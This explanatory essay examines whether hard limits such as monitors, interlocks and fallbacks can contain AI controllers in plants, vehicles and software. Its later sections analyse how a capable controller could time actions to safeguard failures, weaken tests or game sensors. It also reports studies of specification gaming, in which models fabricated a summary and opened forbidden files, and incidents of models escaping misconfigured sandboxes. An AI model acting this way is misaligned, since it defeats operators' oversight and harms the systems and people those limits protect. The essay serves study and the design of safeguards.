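Another school holds that even the fallback need not be verified in advance. The monitor simulates each recovery before relying on it and stores the latest one that ended safely. If it cannot find a new safe recovery, the system follows the stored one. A bug in the fallback may then cause needless interventions, but it should not cause an accident as long as the simulation is accurate, so this approach depends more on the simulation.

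The network's reliability still matters, because it determines how often the system needs the fallback. Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft towards disaster once in 1,000 hours. To keep accidents below one in a billion hours, the monitor, switch and fallback together could fail on no more than one demand in a million. That is ten times better than the best performance in the highest safety integrity level for process plants. If the network went wrong only once in 100,000 hours, the limit would be one failure in 10,000 demands.

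The Air Force already uses the method to test unproven flight software. According to Castrejon, two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, a Learjet and the X-62A, have monitors that confine the software to a "sandbox" smaller than the aircraft's true flight envelope. If the software leaves the sandbox, a human pilot takes over. The margin between the two limits gives the pilot time to recover the aircraft.

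### Tests on a satellite and a simulated road

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tested a neural network in orbit on a CubeSat, a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the Sun moved close to the target, the network turned the sensor away and stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement after about 1,250 seconds. It kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout.

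A separate watchdog program uses the network's internal activity to estimate how likely the network is to meet its requirements. On the flight data, this estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor went off target. Such a warning could give a fallback more time, but the watchdog is a statistical model too and does not limit what the network can command. The researchers have not yet published results for the satellite's safety guardrails, so the flight provides evidence about the network and the watchdog but not about run-time assurance.

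A simulated driving test did compare different monitors. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a car a route with required checkpoints, restricted areas and a limited budget for completing the trip. They then deliberately inserted faults into its high-level commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint. Each method had 108 runs:

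| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallback actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts both driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor did not improve the results because it did not include the mission rules. It responded to the risk of a collision, but a car can enter a restricted area without risking one. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults, but often too late for the car to complete the mission. To be useful, a monitor has to predict whether the car can still meet its requirements, just as the collision monitor has to allow for braking distance.

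These results come from a small simulation in which Tsai and Hariri chose the faults their own monitor was meant to catch. The car's main planner followed fixed rules, except in a smaller trial with a neural network. Even with the best monitor, more than a quarter of the missions failed.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for a Simplex system can be perfectly valid and still not protect a real vehicle. It assumes a correct model, trustworthy sensing, enough time and a valid fallback. In the braking example, the monitor intervenes when it measures a distance of 50 metres, and any one false assumption is enough to cause a crash:

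| Assumption | How it could be false | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 9 m/s |
| Trustworthy sensing | The sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres | 10 m/s |
| Enough time | The brakes take 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 10 m/s |
| Valid fallback | The brakes do not work | 20 m/s |

Engineers can allow for an uncertain model by designing for the worst case, but this makes the system more cautious all the time. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 210 metres to stop. If the monitor were always set for ice, the car could hardly drive in traffic at that speed. If the monitor instead estimated the grip from sensor data, the guarantee would depend on that estimate. The model also includes the surroundings. Auto GCAS relies on a stored map, so it cannot avoid a mast that the map does not show.

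To keep sensor data trustworthy, the input manager in F3269 compares different measurements before passing them on. These comparisons can go wrong, as when the Airbus computers rejected the only working sensor because two frozen ones gave matching readings.

To make sure there is enough time, engineers have to add up every delay between a measurement and the end of the recovery. The 2017 edition of F3269 included delays from the sensors, the monitor's decision, the switch, the recovery function, the movement of the aircraft and, where a person takes over, the human response. A guarantee has to use the longest possible delays rather than the averages, because the computer may be slowest when many things go wrong at once.

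A fallback that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. Stopping is sensible for a car on an empty road, but perhaps not on a level crossing. A manoeuvre verified for an undamaged aircraft may not work after the aircraft loses part of a wing. A rarely used fallback also needs regular proof tests, like a plant's shut-off valve.

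## Whether the harms of a capable AI can be written as limits

A monitor that stops a car short of a wall works in the same way whether a person, a simple program or a neural network is driving. That suggests a general argument for putting hard limits on AI, with four premises:

1. Every seriously harmful action passes through a channel that the limit governs.
2. Engineers can write the harm as a condition on quantities that the limit measures there in time.
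3. A safe state or a fallback controller exists for when the limit acts.
4. The limit fails independently of the controller.

If all four premises are true, the limit bounds the harm whatever the AI's aims or abilities, so the dispute is about whether they are true of a particular system. An AI that sets one valve on a water tank can satisfy all four. Premise 4 raises separate questions about an AI that can reason about its own limits, but the other three can fail even if the AI never tries to get around those limits.

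### Which channels a limit covers

An AI that only sets the tank's valve can do harm only by letting in too much water or too little, so engineers can list the ways this might happen and fit a limit for each.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives language models a channel almost as narrow. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, which are automatic trips like those of an SIS. The language model supervises the ordinary controls. It can move a set point within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It cannot write directly to a valve or change a trip threshold, and an active interlock overrides its requests. The model may set the reactor pressure anywhere from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. If the pressure still reaches 4 bar, an interlock stops the heating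 and opens the vents. At 4.35 bar, another also restricts the feed and stops the plant.

An AI has more possible outputs when it writes a program. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote recipes for a real machine that coats glass with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick. A recipe can contain loops, so nobody can list every possible recipe in advance. The laboratory put its limits in the software that runs the machine. The software checks every command against the agent's access key, which determines which of 17 tools the agent can use. The hardware interlocks apply to the agent as they do to a person at the control panel. Penkov owns the company that sells this software, and nobody has deliberately tried to break the software's protections.

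Both designs satisfy premise 1 by keeping the AI away from everything else. Other kinds of output are harder to confine:

| What the AI produces | What carries it out | Limits that still apply | Harm they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve setting | The valve | Cap on the opening, high-level cut-off, daily total | Dangers that no sensor measures |
| Program code | Any machine that runs the code | Limits on each of those machines | Harm through a machine that has none |
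| Messages | Whoever reads them | Caps on the number of messages and on who receives them | What a single message leads someone to do |
| Advice to an operator | The operator | Plant limits that the operator cannot change | Anything the operator has authority to do |

A limit on an AI's commands does not stop a person from acting on its bad advice, so advice is less safe than it looks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating what language models propose in industrial plants, defines three levels of authority. At the lowest, the model may only explain, recommend checks and suggest passing the decision to someone else. At the middle level it may propose corrective actions for a person to approve, and at the highest it may propose actions on its own within a fixed operating envelope. An operator who follows advice often has more authority than an AI would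 have at any of these levels. For example, a technician with the right key can bypass an interlock, which the agent in OperAItor cannot do. If an AI wrongly advises that a trip is faulty, the technician may bypass it.

Companies can close some channels by running an AI in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. In October 2026, US agencies led by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged developers of the most advanced models to harden their sandboxes and stop models from escaping, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and covers testing, not plants. The equivalent in a plant would be an agent connected only to an interface like OperAItor's. That agent could not email a supplier, search for a manual or repair a program,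 though the company may have wanted an agent for those very abilities.

### One command in two plant states

Even with a single channel, a limit needs the right measurements. The command "open inlet valve for filling" is safe when a tank is half full and dangerous when it is 96 per cent full.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models on 15 pairs of this kind, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. The command in each pair stayed the same, but the state of the machine changed so that the right answer was "allow" in one case and "deny" in the other. In 12 of the pairs, only one measurement differed. The models saw first the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command, the rules and the machine's state. They scored a pair only if they got both answers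 right:

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the state, the two inputs in a pair are identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get one of them wrong. A model that guesses does no better on average. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right in the safe case with probability q and in the dangerous case with probability 1 − q, so it averages one correct answer per pair. The three successes without the state came from random variation between runs.

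This result applies to any model, however capable. The scores with the state apply only to these four models, which are small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably do better. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, as it had to, because the same rules defined the right answers. Its score still confirms that the models had enough information.

Accuracy alone would not have shown that a model was failing to distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right in 34 per cent of the 50 test cases. Mistral Small denied everything and was right in 66 per cent, because about two thirds of the cases were dangerous.

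Filters that look only for harmful wording have the same weakness. Taukoor and colleagues tested two such filters on 28 commands that could break an interlock rule. Llama Guard 3 flagged none, and Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 but also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Telling a model to refuse unsafe actions also had a limited effect. One model turned 83 of 87 requests to bypass a protection into proposed machine actions, and it still did so for 66 of them after being given that instruction. None of these commands reached a real or simulated machine.

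The practical answer is a separate program that reads the plant's own sensors and applies the rules. It has to keep checking after it approves a command. If a light curtain is clear when the program approves a higher speed, but somebody reaches through it a second later, the machine must still stop.

The program's information about the state can also be wrong. Barak Or's review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop, including a safety margin. If an obstruction means that the robot can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should slow down. A check that relied on an old map of an empty aisle would let it continue. The review, whose author runs a company in this field, adds that a safety filter works only if engineers can express the action, the state and the constraint in a form the filter can evaluate.

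### Harm that builds up from permitted steps

The OperAItor experiments show how a series of permitted commands can go wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, 18 ended in a plant stop, which normally means an interlock had shut the process down.

In one scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost most of its capacity. An agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure set point, and the interface permitted every step. The original fault had gone by the time the plant stopped, after about four hours, because a drum in another part of the process had run too low.

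In another scenario the drum itself was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target liquid level. The ordinary controls responded by drawing off more liquid. The plant stopped at minute 23 of the run, compared with minute 46 when no agent intervened.

The interlocks stopped these mistakes from going further, which supports the argument for hard limits. They could because the plant already measured the drum level and had a trip for it. The interlocks also received the plant's true state from the simulation, so a faulty sensor could not give them a wrong reading.

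The sputtering machine had no such measurement for some of its failures. One recipe passed every check without a warning and produced a mirror whose repeating layers were 20 per cent too thick, because the carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. Another recipe ran to the end with no glass in the holder. The laboratory discovered both problems by examining the results. The agent then used the measurements to correct the first recipe, and the error fell to 2.3 per cent and then 0.8 per cent. A bad mirror wastes only time and material, so the laboratory could tolerate such failures and learn from them.

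Messages are harder to measure. Suppose an agent leaks 5,000 customer records by putting one in each of 5,000 emails. A cap on the size of an email would not stop any of them, and a cap of 50 records a day would work only if the limiting device could recognise a customer record however the agent had worded it. For a false rumour, it isn't clear what the device should count.

### Checking the consequences first

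A limit can catch some of these cases by examining a proposal's likely effects before the plant receives it. ADMITBench does this with five tests, which check whether the proposal is complete, whether valid evidence supports it, whether it addresses the relevant hazard, whether the AI has the authority and has followed the procedure, and whether the predicted physical effects are acceptable.

A proposal that fails any one of ADMITBench's tests is ruled out. If the weighted test scores were added together, a proposal with no valid evidence but perfect marks for everything else would score 0.85 out of 1. Instead it gets no score, just as a pressure trip activates even when the temperature reading is good. Waiting, checking a sensor and calling for help all count as valid proposals. Misra and colleagues have so far written rules for two simulated process settings and have not published results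 for any language model.

Vyas and Mercangöz, who also worked on ADMITBench, built its tests into OperAItor and compared them with other kinds of check. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The rule tests leave out the prediction of physical effects unless the column is labelled otherwise.

| Model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Rule tests | Rule tests and simulation |
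|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

No check was best in every case. Asking the same model to judge its own proposals increased the number of stops in two of the five rows. The rule tests helped Llama most, but they also required it to fill in a structured form and gave it detailed feedback, which may explain some of the improvement. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

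The simulation copied the plant exactly, including its faults, and looked 30 minutes ahead. No real plant would have a model this accurate, yet between 5 and 12 scenarios still ended in a stop. Some of the faults had no easy remedy.

In a separate trial, a test agent made 20 proposals that were meant to be inadmissible. The rule tests blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. The paper does not explain the other eight.

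### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for extending such limits to capable AI. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper's approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

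For the water tank, the world model is the equation for how fast the level rises, the specification is that the level must never exceed 9 metres, and the proof is the calculation that puts the cut-off at 8.95 metres.

A good enough world model would let engineers limit outcomes instead of commands. A clamp can keep a valve from opening more than 60 per cent, but with such a model engineers could forbid any output that leads to a flood, including a line of code or a piece of advice. This would help with premise 1 as well as premise 2, and the AI itself could remain a black box.

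Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some useful specifications are already achievable, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, a collision is much easier to define than the correct recognition of a pedestrian in a camera image, which is hard to pin down. The world model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, as long as the specification holds across that whole range. They also expected AI to do much of the proof writing, and AI has since become far better at formal mathematics.

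Critics reply that most of the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification rather than the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues largely concede this about specifications, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

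Engineers could measure something easier in place of harm, but a substitute that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. If a plant judged an AI's advice by how few alarms followed, the AI could score well by recommending higher alarm thresholds.

World models have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model's probability of error is at most ε at each step, a proof based on it holds in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and close to zero for 100,000 steps, which an agent taking one step a second would complete in a little over a day.

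*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system searching for the best plan tends to favour plans whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a vessel's limit is 97 bar and every available plan would push it to 100. The model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 bar, so the chance that it wrongly predicts less than 97 bar for any one plan is about 1 in 740. If the errors are independent, an AI that considers 100 plans has a 13 per cent chance of finding one that passes the check, and an AI that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the AI only has to choose the plan with the best prediction. A more capable planner can therefore make the same check less reliable, although the argument was supposed to work for an AI of any ability.

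Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include uncertainty in the world model, so that a weak model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is sound, but for open-ended tasks the guarantee may be too weak to be useful, or the limit may have to block almost every action.

They also argue that an AI could be dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a fairly predictable world. But the AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might choose.

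Finally, they answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a world model to a set of tests with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't make an accurate model of human society any easier to build.

Later work tries to make learned models easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent would keep measuring its prediction errors and correcting the model. This is a research programme, and it is most promising where the important quantities can be measured. For the foreseeable future, engineers can probably write good specifications for pressure, speed and money, but not for the effects of everything an AI might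 tell people.

### What stopping leaves behind

Premise 3 requires that the system have a safe state to enter when the limit acts. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design in which a language model proposes an action, a separate validator accepts or rejects it, and an engineered fallback takes over after a set number of rejections.

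Most of OperAItor's configurations with a check send no new command after four rejected proposals. But with no commands at all, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Doing nothing is acceptable there only because the interlocks can still bring the plant to a safe state. In four scenarios, the condenser had lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits. The right response was to call for help, though a combination of actions might have worked.

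The fallback also has to arrive in time. After one kind of pump failure, the simulated plant stopped in just under seven minutes if nobody acted. Mistral 7B took an average of 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision, with a simulation checking its proposals. The delay did no harm in the experiment because the plant's clock was paused while the agent and the checks ran, but on a real plant the decision would probably have come too late.

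The sputtering machine, which is real, has several problems of this kind. The software replies to an abort command as soon as it accepts the request, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds. If a recipe has opened a dialogue box, the shutdown can stall until a person closes the box. If the connection drops after a command, the agent cannot tell whether the machine carried it out, so it has to check the machine's state before doing anything else.

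The machine also paused at the same fault in five consecutive runs, and each time the agent retried the step successfully. These pauses were not safe. Nobody had defined a safe condition for a pause, so the machine closed no valves and left the gas flowing.

A software agent stopped while moving records between databases can leave the task half done. Engineers can sometimes create a safe state by choosing the order of the steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to replace the security keys on 200 servers. If the agent leaves the old keys valid until every server has a new one, the company can stop it at any point without causing an outage. Choosing the order of the steps can't reverse the effects of an email that customers have already read.

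Open-ended work may also have no simple fallback controller. No basic program can take over a half-finished negotiation or software project the way a basic braking program can take over from a neural network that drives a car. The fallback is usually a person, who needs to know what the agent has done and be able to continue without it.

Official guidance for plants also relies on people. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and controls that run physical equipment. Under these principles, operators should keep people responsible for safety decisions and make sure an AI system can fail safely. CISA, the NSA and NIST have also released ten practices for "super intelligence incident readiness", according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance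 to OT*. Nozomi, which sells monitoring systems for plants, applies the practices to tasks such as keeping an equipment inventory and detecting unusual behaviour.

Many operators could not run their plants by hand for long. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The coalition is an industry group, and its November 2026 report calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. If AI agents take over more of the daily work, operators will get less practice at running the plant and will be less able to take over if the agents fail.

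## Whether a limit stays independent of a controller that can reason about it

Engineers who calculate the reliability of a plant's safety trip assume that dangerous conditions occur by chance. A blocked outlet, for example, is no more likely on a day when the shut-off valve is stuck. An AI that understands the plant could wait for such a day, or could learn by trial and error that it gets more done on days when nothing stops it. Premise 4 of the argument for hard limits, that the limit fails independently of the controller, is therefore harder to satisfy for a capable AI than for a chance fault such as a blocked outlet.

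### Three meanings of independence

A limit can be independent of a controller in one sense and not in another:

| Meaning of independence | How a plant can lose it | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| No shared hardware or cause of failure | One flood disables the controller and the trip | The share of failures that affect both |
| No shared error about the world | Both rely on the same wrong estimate of how fast the pressure rises | Prediction errors, but only in conditions that somebody has tested |
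| No influence by the controller | Staff postpone a test of the trip on the controller's advice | Who has access to what, but no standard failure rate |

Standards such as IEC 61511 mainly quantify dependence that comes from shared hardware and shared causes. The current edition also requires a security assessment, which covers some kinds of influence, but engineers can't look up the probability that a controller will persuade a technician to skip a test.

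Systems can share errors even when their equipment is completely separate. Two computers from different makers, with separate power supplies, may run models trained on the same plant records. If those records contain no hard frosts, both models may expect a frozen valve to close on time. Wang and colleagues warn that when one model both proposes actions and scores them, the shared data and internal representations create a common-mode failure. They add that a model used to evaluate another system is useful only if it is sufficiently independent of it.

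Suppose the controller's model wrongly accepts one dangerous action in 100, and so does the model that checks it. If their errors are unrelated, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. If they make the same errors, one in 100 does. Inspecting the hardware would not reveal which is the case. A pressure switch avoids most of this problem because it compares one measurement with one number. But engineers choose that number based on what they believe about the vessel. If the vessel has corroded since then, the switch and an AI that learned from the original design documents will both be wrong.

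A controller can affect a limit without changing it directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists predictive maintenance as a use of AI in plants. An AI that schedules maintenance might well decide when staff test the shut-off valves. If it stretched a yearly test to every three years, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would triple. A target for reducing downtime would be enough to lead the AI to do this, even if it had no aim of weakening the trip.

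### When the controller picks the moment

Consider the pressure trip with a PFD of 0.005, which fails 0.01 times a year and which staff test once a year. If the plant needs the trip by chance 0.1 times a year, the trip is absent when needed

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year,

or about once in 2,000 years. The rate is so low because two unlikely events have to coincide. A failed trip goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the chance that the plant needs it during those six months is about one in 20.

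Suppose a controller can raise the pressure and does so only when the trip has failed. Almost every trip failure then leads to an accident, because the accident no longer depends on the pressure happening to rise at that time. The accident rate approaches the trip's failure rate of 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years, which is 20 times the rate for the same equipment when pressure rises coincide with trip failures only by chance.

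This calculation assumes that the controller discovers each failure immediately, before the staff do. If the controller takes time s to discover a failure, and the staff test the trip at intervals of T, the controller can use only a fraction 1 − s/T of the failures. A controller that needs a month could use 11 out of 12 failures with yearly tests and none with monthly tests. Monthly tests would not help against a controller that discovers failures immediately, though they would make accidents by chance 12 times rarer than yearly tests would.

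A second channel still helps. If a tenth of failures affect both channels, the whole trip fails about once in 900 years, so a controller that waits for such a failure can cause an accident at most that often. The usual calculation for the same design, however, gives once in 19,000 years.

Planned bypasses are a bigger problem than hidden failures because the controller may know about them in advance. If staff bypass the trip once a year for a test while the plant keeps running, the controller has a chance to act without that limit every year instead of once a century. Staff can address this by taking control away from the AI before each bypass. If the controller could disable the trip, as the Triton intruders tried to do, the trip's failure rate would no longer limit how often the controller could act without it.

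A controller can learn to exceed a limit without any intent to cause harm. If its training rewards output and penalises every shutdown, it learns to keep the pressure just below the trip point. If the trip then fails while the controller is still learning, a small overshoot brings more output and no penalty, so the controller learns to go a little further next time.

### Evidence that AI systems use the gaps they find

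In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores well in a way that its developers did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want, is safe from it. The proof does not show how often an AI will game a proxy.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models, mostly from 2025, on eight kinds of task with a loophole. All the leading models used loopholes in most of the eight settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of tasks described in separate files, but the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. The scoring program checked only that each answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the file was empty, read the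 scoring program and made up a summary.

The same researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after it was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the task, or letting them give up, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

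Newer agents behave similarly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, most with a planted clue to a shortcut that an honest worker would not take. In one example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to demonstrate its own ability. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the submission in its next step.

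The overall cheating score ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work honestly often lowered the rate but did not reliably prevent cheating. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. The low score for Opus 5.5 is encouraging, although Phan and colleagues point out that it shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

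These experiments tested whether agents respect expectations, which are soft limits at best. Nothing stopped the protein designer from opening the file. The results show that agents often look for gaps and use them, which matters for premise 4. They don't show that agents can defeat a working barrier.

The evidence about actual barriers is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used the company's own sandbox tooling, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models exploited configuration mistakes but did not compromise any system outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions,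 with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far.

In a more serious case, according to Phan and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company. Together, these cases show that a software boundary can hold against capable models, but engineers can't use them to estimate its probability of failure as they would for a valve.

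### Limits that no software can change

An overflow pipe at 9 metres on the water tank would keep the water from rising much further, provided the pipe can carry the pump's full 60 cubic metres an hour. It works by gravity, so the controller has nothing to reprogram. A relief valve on a pressure vessel and a mechanical stop on a control surface also leave the controller nothing to reprogram.

The pipe can still clog, and its size depends on an assumption about the flow, so it may be too narrow if the owner fits a larger pump. Physical limits are also inflexible. A fixed restriction that holds the inflow to 40 cubic metres an hour would do so even when the town needed 60 to fight a fire. And physical limits work only on physical quantities, so they can't stop a controller from giving false advice.

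Software can sometimes change a limit built into hardware. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes three layers for machines such as drone swarms. AI software makes plans. Programmable chips called FPGAs enforce rules about timing and authorisation, such as waiting for a person's approval before a sensitive action. Close to the motors, analogue or embedded circuits cap the thrust and can trigger an emergency override, independently of the layers above.

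An FPGA runs its rules in hardware, but engineers can load new rules into it when a mission changes. Borghoff and colleagues list safe reconfiguration among the unsolved problems. If the AI's computer can send the new rules, the chip is no more independent of the AI than a program would be. A designer could require somebody to plug a cable into the device, but then every legitimate change would need a site visit. The FPGA proposal is a concept without a prototype, so it has no record of failures to examine.

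### Sensors that measure different things

A controller can defeat a sensor without tampering with it. Suppose a reactor's trip reads the temperature at one point, and the controller loses production whenever the trip acts. The controller may find a flow pattern that keeps that point cool while another part of the reactor overheats. The thermometer still measures that point accurately, but its reading no longer shows how hot the rest of the reactor is.

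A second thermometer elsewhere would make this harder. A pressure sensor might be better, because an overheating reaction often raises the pressure wherever the hot spot is. Using different kinds of sensor also protects against shared errors, since a condition that distorts one reading may not affect the other. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against alternative sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

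More sensors mean more maintenance and more false trips. If each sensor causes a false trip once in ten years, a plant that either of two sensors can trip alone has one every five years. Requiring both to agree removes most false trips, but then one sensor that misses the hazard disables the protection. A common compromise is to trip when two out of three agree, although on the A321 from Bilbao two frozen sensors overrode the one that worked.

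The limit must also receive its readings directly from the sensors. If all the sensors report through a network that the AI can write to, adding more of them gives little protection, because the AI could alter all their readings. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This protects the sensors and the trip, but the AI can then only advise unless the plant adds a separate, narrow channel for its commands.

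### Limits held by another party

An owner who controls a limit can relax it when it becomes inconvenient, and an AI that works for the owner may be able to argue for doing so. Both are less able to weaken a limit that someone else controls. The Market Access Rule, for example, gives the broker, not the customer, direct and exclusive control of the checks. A bank could likewise refuse payments by a company's AI agent above a daily total, even if the agent or a hurried manager asked for an exception.

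The agent could still influence the bank by writing a convincing request for a higher total. The bank could protect itself by requiring a named person to confirm each increase through a separate channel, and by waiting a day before applying it. Both measures would delay legitimate payments. The bank knows less about the company's business than the company does, so it is more likely to set the total too high or too low.

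Another risk is that each party relies on the other to have done the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were given instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

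The models were supposed to be isolated but were not, and in at least one case no one noticed for months. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

A proof test would probably have caught this mistake, as it does for a stuck valve. Before each run, a simple program could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and the run would start only if the connection failed. Anthropic's case also shows how a shared supplier can become a common cause of failure, since one configuration mistake can affect every company that relies on that supplier for isolation.

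### Controllers with no model of their safeguards

A controller cannot time its actions around a safeguard it has no information about. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to run a power grid from rewards alone, with no information about the safety constraints. A separate shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. The network has far less information about the safeguard than a language model that has read the manuals for such systems.

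Experiments with older language models offer some support. Phan and colleagues report that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. But the difference varies by task. In the protein tasks, GPT-5 cheated 5 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 70 per cent, while in the creative writing tasks GPT-5 cheated 95 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 35 per cent. Both models are also much more general than a grid controller.

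Good behaviour in a test does not show that a controller is safe in this way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on small puzzles, including one about how an agent responds to the possibility of interruption. The models appeared to behave safely in that puzzle, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood it. A more capable model might understand it and behave differently. Designers who want a controller to know nothing about its safeguards therefore have to restrict its inputs and training rather than infer its ignorance from its behaviour.

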